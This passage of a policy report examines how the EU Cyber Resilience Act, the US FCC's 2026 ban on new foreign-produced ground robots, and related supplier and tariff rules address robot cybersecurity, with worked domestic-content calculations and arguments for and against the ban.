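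Open-source projects need different treatment, because volunteers have no sales revenue to pay a laboratory. A robot maker that uses an open-source package must check it with due care, report any flaw it finds to the package's maintainers and share any fix it has written. The law also allows the Commission to set up voluntary attestation programmes, in which developers, users or others assess a package against the CRA. "Attestation" here means a human assessment, not a report from a chip. Every robot maker that uses the package could then use the same assessment. In June 2026, the Commission was still waiting for a report on the idea.

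Outside testing is useful because most of the errors researchers have found in robots were missing logins or overly broad permissions, which a maker can overlook in its own product. South Korea's inspectors found weaknesses in all six vacuums they tested. A tester with two vacuums and two accounts could probably have found the DJI and Shark errors within days by trying to control each vacuum with the other's credentials, a test that costs far less than a full assessment.

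The CRA requires makers to test their products regularly, and according to Orrick, repeating the same tests at intervals is not enough. But it does not require outside testing for products in its default category. A better rule would require a short outside test of logins, permissions and updates for any camera-equipped robot used in homes or workplaces, once its maker has sold, say, a thousand of them. Below that number, self-assessment and the occasional test purchase seem enough, since an error would expose fewer people and the full fee for outside testing could put the maker out of business.

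## Restricting robots by where they were produced

An outside test can find a missing login, but it cannot show what the maker will put into future updates or whether a government will order the maker to misuse them. A country that distrusts a maker can ban its robots. The United States adopted something close to such a ban on 28 July 2026, but the rule is based on where the factory is and what the parts cost, not on who controls the software.

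### The government's reasons

In 2021, the FCC's Covered List named only companies, such as Huawei and Hikvision, but it has since grown to include entire categories of foreign-produced technology (Badgi, 2026, *The FCC Covered List*).

The FCC cannot add to the list on its own. The law requires it to carry out determinations by national security agencies, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). A group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC its determination about robots on 27 July, and the restriction took effect the next day.

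The FCC notice quotes two grounds from the determination. One is dependence on foreign suppliers, which could disrupt the economy and national security. The other is cybersecurity. Networked robots give attackers ways to manipulate data and physical movement, and hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to watch Americans. Morrison Foerster notes that the government also cited the growing use of robots in defence and in guarding critical infrastructure.

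According to K&L Gates, the most notable evidence in the determination is a case of remote access to household robots, probably the DJI flaw. This case is weak evidence for a rule based on where robots are produced, because the same robot built in Ohio could have had the same faulty cloud service.

### Which machines count

The definition has several parts, and a machine must meet all of them. As Sidley summarises it, an "advanced robotic device":

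- travels over the ground and can operate at a distance from a human operator;
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any dock;
- has a sensor;
- has a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second;
- has software that controls it.

The warehouse robot meets every part of the definition. Most robot vacuums do too, because the weight includes the dock. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* also lists robotic lawn mowers and delivery robots. Sidley thinks household robots were included deliberately, since part of the evidence concerned such robots.

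Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds* reports that the software part expressly includes "AI or machine-learning model weights". This wording rules out the argument, still open under the CRA, that a file of learned numbers is not software. It has little practical effect, because almost any mobile robot also has ordinary navigation code. The weights help determine whether a machine counts as a robot, but where they come from does not determine whether the robot is foreign-produced.

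The exclusions cover rail vehicles, drones, unmanned underwater vehicles, medical devices, fixed industrial robots and connected vehicles of any weight. Drones have their own entry on the list, and a separate Commerce Department rule applies to connected cars.

Because fixed robots are left out, the parcel-picking arm probably stops being part of an advanced robotic device when it is bolted to a packing table instead of mounted on a wheeled base, even if its cameras, network link and model weights stay the same. A fixed arm can reach fewer people, which is some reason to treat it differently. But it can still record a workplace, and its maker can still switch it off from abroad.

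### Old models stay on sale

The restriction applies to new models. Shops can keep importing and selling any model that the FCC authorized before 28 July 2026, and owners can keep using the robots they have. According to Sidley, a model that was in a warehouse on that date but had no authorization counts as new. Software patches for authorized models depend on a waiver that runs until at least January 2029.

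The restriction does not affect sales to the federal government, so an army base could buy a new foreign-produced robot that a private warehouse cannot, unless procurement law forbids the purchase.

The rule's most awkward consequence for security is that it favours old designs. Emerson Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, points out that Unitree's G1 remains on sale. Researchers have taken over robots in that family several times. If Unitree designed a successor with a proper root of trust and no shared keys, the new model would need special permission to enter the US market, but the G1 would not.

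Improving an old model's hardware is difficult too, because the existing waiver covers only software. The maker of a foreign-produced robot would need a separate FCC waiver to replace a processor with a flaw in its read-only code.

Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026) reports that the FCC granted Intel a one-year waiver on 22 October, saying it would prevent disruption to domestic chip manufacturing. This is probably the waiver that the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*, published five days later, describes as the first to allow hardware changes to an already authorized robot. Wiley expects the FCC to consider more such requests while its permanent rules on older equipment are pending. A small robot maker with a flawed chip would have a weaker case than Intel, which could point to an effect on a whole industry.

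### Working out whether a robot is foreign-produced

A robot is foreign-produced if it does not qualify as a "domestic end product" under the Buy American rules, which the US government wrote for its own purchases. To qualify, the robot must be manufactured in the United States, and domestic components must make up more than 65% of the cost of all its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029.

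Suppose the maker assembles the warehouse robot in Ohio from parts that cost $10,000.

| Component | Cost | Where it was made |
|---|---|---|
| Frame and lift | $2,900 | United States |
| Battery | $1,900 | United States |
| Main computer | $1,400 | United States |
| Motor drives | $1,500 | Japan |
| Laser scanner | $1,500 | Germany |
| Cameras | $800 | China |

The domestic parts cost $6,200, or 62% of the total, so the robot fails the test and counts as foreign-produced despite its American assembly. If the maker switches to American cameras at the same price, the share becomes:

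7,000 ÷ 10,000 = 70%

The robot now passes, but a new model with the same parts would fail under the higher threshold in 2029. The maker would have to replace more than $500 worth of foreign parts for the new model to pass.

The domestic share can also change when the parts stay the same. If the maker keeps the Chinese cameras but gets the German scanner for $900 instead of $1,500, the total falls to $9,400. The domestic share is then 6,200 ÷ 9,400, or about 66%, so the robot counts as a domestic product instead of a threat to national security.

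Parts from allies count as foreign. Sidley contrasts this with the test for defence purchases, which gives credit for components from countries that have procurement agreements with the United States, including Japan and Germany. Under that test, the first robot would score 92%, losing credit only for its cameras. A robot could therefore meet the content rule for sale to the armed forces but fail the one for sale to a grocery warehouse.

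The test also applies only to parts that go directly into the finished robot. A main computer manufactured in Texas counts as domestic at its full cost, even if its Wi-Fi chip and that chip's firmware come from abroad. Such firmware is among the hardest software in the robot to check.

The calculation does not include where the maker writes its code or who can sign an update. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* confirms that a robot designed by a foreign company but produced in the United States may fall outside the ban. The table applies the test to four hypothetical robots in 2027.

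| Maker | Assembled in | Domestic parts | Who signs updates | Foreign-produced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | United States | 62% | Staff in Ohio | Yes |
| American | Mexico | 70% | Staff in Ohio | Yes |
| Chinese | United States | 70% | Staff in Shenzhen | No |
| Chinese | China | 10% | Staff in Shenzhen | Yes |

A foreign government could pressure the people who hold the third robot's signing key, which is the risk that worries security officials most. The robot needs no exemption from the Covered List, but other laws, such as the US rules on bulk data, might still restrict it.

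Federal purchasing rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products from the component-cost part of the test. If that exemption also applies here, a robot on general sale would need only American assembly, and the 62% robot in the first row would pass. Some lawyers think it may apply. Alden disagrees because the exemption refers to government "acquisitions", whereas the Covered List governs import, marketing and sale. Alden wants the FCC to settle the matter. Alden's reading fits the wording better, but a maker that has to certify its robot would be unwise to rely on either reading until the FCC decides.

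### What a Conditional Approval application asks

The maker of a foreign-produced robot can ask for a Conditional Approval from the Department of War, as the US government now calls its defence department. Questions about software finally enter at this stage. According to Sidley, Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* and Fenwick, the application covers:

- the company's structure, owners and investors;
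- a bill of materials and the sources of the parts;
- the country where the maker designed the robot, and the origin of its on-board software;
- the companies responsible for software updates;
- a plan to move production to the United States, with figures for new jobs, factory space and investment.

A company officer must certify the application. After approval, the company reports every quarter on its progress against the plan. If the company breaks its commitments, the department can end the approval and bar it from applying again. The department has full discretion, and its decisions are final.

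The last item on the list has little to do with the danger of a hijacked robot. A maker with mediocre security and a large investment plan might do better on it than a Swedish maker with excellent security and no wish to build an American factory, which could fail. Sidley reads the process as industrial policy carried out through licensing, and the required figures for hiring and floor area support that reading.

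The first approval for a robot came on 9 September 2026, six weeks after the restriction began. A notice from the FCC (2026) exempts four models from Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of garden and forestry machines. The approval has no end date, whereas approvals for routers last about 18 months.

The same notice lists 21 companies with approved routers and 18 with approved drones or drone parts, so companies can clearly get exemptions. None of the 21 router companies appears to be based in mainland China, although several are from Taiwan. The ban applies to every foreign country, but the government seems to distinguish between countries when it grants exemptions. This is a defensible way to separate allies from rivals, but the government decides case by case and publishes little of its reasoning.

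Makers have until 1 January 2028 to apply, and companies that comply today could miss that deadline. The maker of the robot with 70% domestic parts has no reason to apply while its robot passes the test. When its next model fails the 75% threshold in 2029, it will be too late to apply. Unless the department extends the deadline, the maker should find more American parts before 2029 or change its plans while it can still apply.

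### The rule for connected cars

The Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles addresses a similar danger in passenger cars, which also carry cameras, radios and software that the maker can change. Its restrictions depend on who controls the technology rather than where the car is assembled.

The January 2025 rule restricts software for automated driving and external communication if it comes from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or can direct. It applies to software starting with model year 2027 and to communication hardware starting with model year 2030. The FCC's entry for robots, by contrast, took effect immediately.

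The part of the rule most relevant to robots is its exemption for older software. It covers software that existed before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters it afterwards. A carmaker can therefore keep some old Chinese code if a company outside such control takes over the updates. This condition matches the actual risk much more closely, because a program is less dangerous once its author can no longer change it.

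A rule of this kind would reverse the results for the first three of the four robots in the table. Both American makers could sell their robots if their software had no restricted links, but the Chinese maker with the American factory could not. Neither rule would allow the fourth robot to be sold.

Such a rule would be harder to enforce than the FCC's cost test, because an inspector can check the price of a laser scanner on an invoice but cannot tell a contractor's nationality from a compiled program. It would also raise questions about model weights that the cost test avoids. GR00T N1.7 is partly derived from an Alibaba model, so a regulator would have to decide whether a policy that an American company fine-tuned from it still had a Chinese link. The vehicle rule excludes open-source software and firmware, but it is debatable whether published weights count as open source when nobody outside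 the company has seen the training data.

### Excluding suppliers

In January 2026 the European Commission also proposed restrictions based on the supplier. Its revised Cybersecurity Act would let it designate countries that raise serious cybersecurity concerns, then stop high-risk suppliers from those countries providing key technology in 18 critical sectors, which range from energy to postal services. The most definite requirement is for mobile phone networks, whose operators would have to remove such suppliers' equipment.

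For robots, the proposal differs from the US approach mainly in restricting use by critical organisations rather than general sale. If regulators decided that sorting robots were key technology, a large parcel company might have to stop using a Chinese maker's robots, while a bookshop could still buy them. This concentrates the cost where an attack would do most harm, but it does not protect households, where cameras are most intrusive.

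American lawmakers have also considered supplier rules. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Krishnamoorthi, 2025) proposed robot security provisions for the annual defence bill. It defines a covered company as one based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or subject to the influence or control of one of those governments. Such a company would still be covered if it built its robots in an American factory.

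The FCC now has a rule of this type for parts. Since 13 October 2026 it has refused authorization to certain equipment containing "logic-bearing" components, such as processors, from companies named on the Covered List. According to *Covered List Roundup*, the FCC has already blocked two products containing components from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. The rule applies only where the component's maker could not itself have obtained authorization for the finished product, and it does not cover parts from the many foreign companies not on the list. Unlike the 65% test, it distinguishes a chip that can run hostile code from a steel frame. It is hard to tell which companies the rule covers, though, because no single official list includes every affected subsidiary.

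### Other American measures

Congress was considering a bill on robots before the FCC acted. The Washington Times (2026) reports that House Republicans and Democrats introduced the GUARD Act on 3 June 2026. The bill would require national security agencies to review humanoid and four-legged robots made by China and certain other countries. An agency would have 30 days to report its determination to Congress, and other security agencies would have 180 days to review it and report their own (U.S. House of Representatives, *GUARD Act*, 2026).

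The FCC's entry came eight weeks later and covers far more kinds of robot, so it made much of the bill redundant. Passing the bill could still be useful, because a later administration could not cancel a statute on its own and agencies would have to explain themselves to Congress.

According to Cleary Trade Watch, section 163 of the House defence bill, H.R. 8800, would ban military purchases of foreign adversaries' humanoid robots. This would close part of the gap left by the exemption for federal purchases. Congress was still working on the bill in early December 2026.

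Tariffs are a third instrument. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department opened an investigation of robots and industrial machinery under this law in 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology contributed comments to the investigation in *Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics and Industrial Machinery*. A presidential proclamation on robots followed in October 2026.

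A tariff makes a foreign robot more expensive but leaves the maker's signing key where it was. It can also interfere with the production test. The Buy American rules include import duty in the cost of a component, so a duty on parts raises the foreign share. Suppose a duty of 30% applied to the $3,000 of foreign parts in the 70% robot. Those parts would then cost $3,900, and the domestic share would be:

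7,000 ÷ 10,900 ≈ 64%

The robot would fail the 65% test even if its design did not change. A government that wants more robots built at home would have to exempt such parts from duty or accept that the two policies conflict.

### The case for keeping foreign robots out

Alden begins by noting that robots sense their surroundings all the time, accept commands or updates over a network, and move. A maker that turned hostile could therefore collect data, withhold updates, switch the robots off, or use them to attack people and infrastructure.

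Rules on where data may go don't limit the maker's control over updates or make it responsible for repairs. A law that required the warehouse's camera images to stay in the United States would not stop the maker from sending a signed update that disabled every robot, or oblige it to repair libframe. Even the data would be protected only if the robots had no hidden channel back to the maker, which an owner can hardly prove.

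This is the strongest part of the argument, and the other measures do not fully address it. Even the most thorough, in which a laboratory rebuilds and inspects the software, covers only one release at a time.

Banning humanoids now would displace little, because few work in American homes and factories. If the government waited until there were millions, it would have to pay to replace them or accept the risk. Alden compares this to foreign telecoms equipment, which became deeply embedded in American networks before the government acted. The argument is sound for humanoids but weaker for robot vacuums, which are already common.

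Alden also hopes that the ban will create demand for an "American Unitree", a cheap and open robot on which others can build. In Alden's view, an American company cannot rationally invest in such a robot while competing with subsidised Chinese production. This may be right, but the argument is about industry and would hold equally if every Chinese robot were perfectly secure.

### The case against

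None of the ten security failures described earlier involved a hostile maker, and two were in American companies' products (Shark vacuums and Ghost Robotics' Vision 60). Critics can fairly argue that requiring makers to patch their products would have done more to address the known cases than banning foreign production.

However, past cases are a poor guide to an attack that a government would save for a crisis. Suppose a country has 100,000 robots from one manufacturer in use. Suppose also that each year there is a 20% chance that criminals exploit an unpatched flaw to take over 1,000 of them, and a 0.1% chance that a foreign government orders the manufacturer to disable all of them.

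- Criminals: 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 robots a year on average.
- Hostile maker: 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 robots a year on average.

On these invented figures, unpatched software is the larger risk on average. But the second risk is that 100,000 robots stop on the same day, perhaps while hospitals and ports already face other attacks. A warehouse operator might sensibly spend its money on patches, while a government worries more about the rarer event. Much of the disagreement depends on which of these two losses a person has in mind and how likely they think the order is, which nobody has good data on.

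The calculation for a hostile maker also applies to a friendly maker whose signing key a foreign spy has stolen. A ban on foreign production doesn't protect against a stolen key. Requiring a minimum number of signatures on each update, or letting the owner veto updates, would help in both cases.

Excluding foreign robots can also weaken security. American buyers may keep old robots longer because the replacements cost more. Foreign makers that cannot sell new models in the country have less reason to keep patching the old ones, and the waiver allows patches but does not require them. A ban could therefore make withheld updates, one of the dangers Alden describes, more likely for the robots that remain.

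Startups and laboratories fear losing access to the robots they use for development. According to Alden, American researchers and startups overwhelmingly use Unitree's robots because no other humanoid on sale comes with an open development platform. Alden still calls the concern unfounded. Under current rules, an organisation can import up to 4,000 units of each unauthorized model for testing, evaluation or product development. Alden supports the FCC's proposal to cut this limit to 40.

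Forty robots would be plenty for most university laboratories, so the fear of losing research access looks exaggerated. But a startup that spends two years developing software on a new foreign robot under the import exemption cannot then sell that robot with its software to American warehouses. It would have to use an older authorized model, get an approval, or move its work to an American machine that may not yet exist.

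Parts are a more immediate difficulty, since the domestic supply of robot components is still underdeveloped. Alden accepts this and proposes that the Department of War publish clear criteria for approval. American makers would qualify if they assembled their robots in the United States, bought components from secure allied suppliers and had a credible plan to move to domestic ones. This would be a clear improvement and would let the 62% robot qualify. It would be simpler to count allied parts towards the test itself, as the defence purchasing rules already do.

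If the aim is to keep hostile governments from controlling robots, the test should depend on who can sign an update, who can send a command and which government can compel them. Manufacture in an American factory with a high share of American parts does not establish any of this. The present rule is easier to administer and may well help American manufacturers, but it excludes some safe robots and admits some that are dangerous by its own reasoning.

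### Companies and China

The companies most directly affected disagree about the ban. *MassRobotics shares member survey results around FCC restrictions* (Demaitre, 2026) reports an August survey by a robotics cluster in Boston. The 14 companies that responded ranged from solo founders to organisations of more than 200 people. Of these, 43% called the ruling beneficial or very beneficial, 43% called it detrimental or very detrimental, and 14% expected no impact.

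The three groups contained six, six and two companies, respectively. A sample this small, from one cluster, is weak evidence of the industry's overall balance of opinion, but the pattern within it is more informative. Companies that already produced in the United States mostly saw an advantage, while those with even partly foreign supply chains mostly saw a costly disruption. One respondent expected to have to move its headquarters to the United States.

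Four of the 14 planned to move production to the United States but had not started. Their most common request was for networks of vetted domestic suppliers. Several noted that motors, sensors, power supplies and robot arms come largely from East Asia. Some worried about the approval process, which can take four to eight weeks, and about a policy change around the midterm elections.

Companies also feared retaliation from China, which can restrict exports of the rare-earth magnets that strong, compact motors depend on. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets that contain them. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that month that the controls had affected production of the company's Optimus humanoid.

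The 65% test would not reveal this kind of dependence. If a company in Michigan builds a motor around a Chinese magnet, the whole motor counts as an American component, and the robot that contains it can pass as a domestic product even though its production depends on a supply of Chinese magnets.
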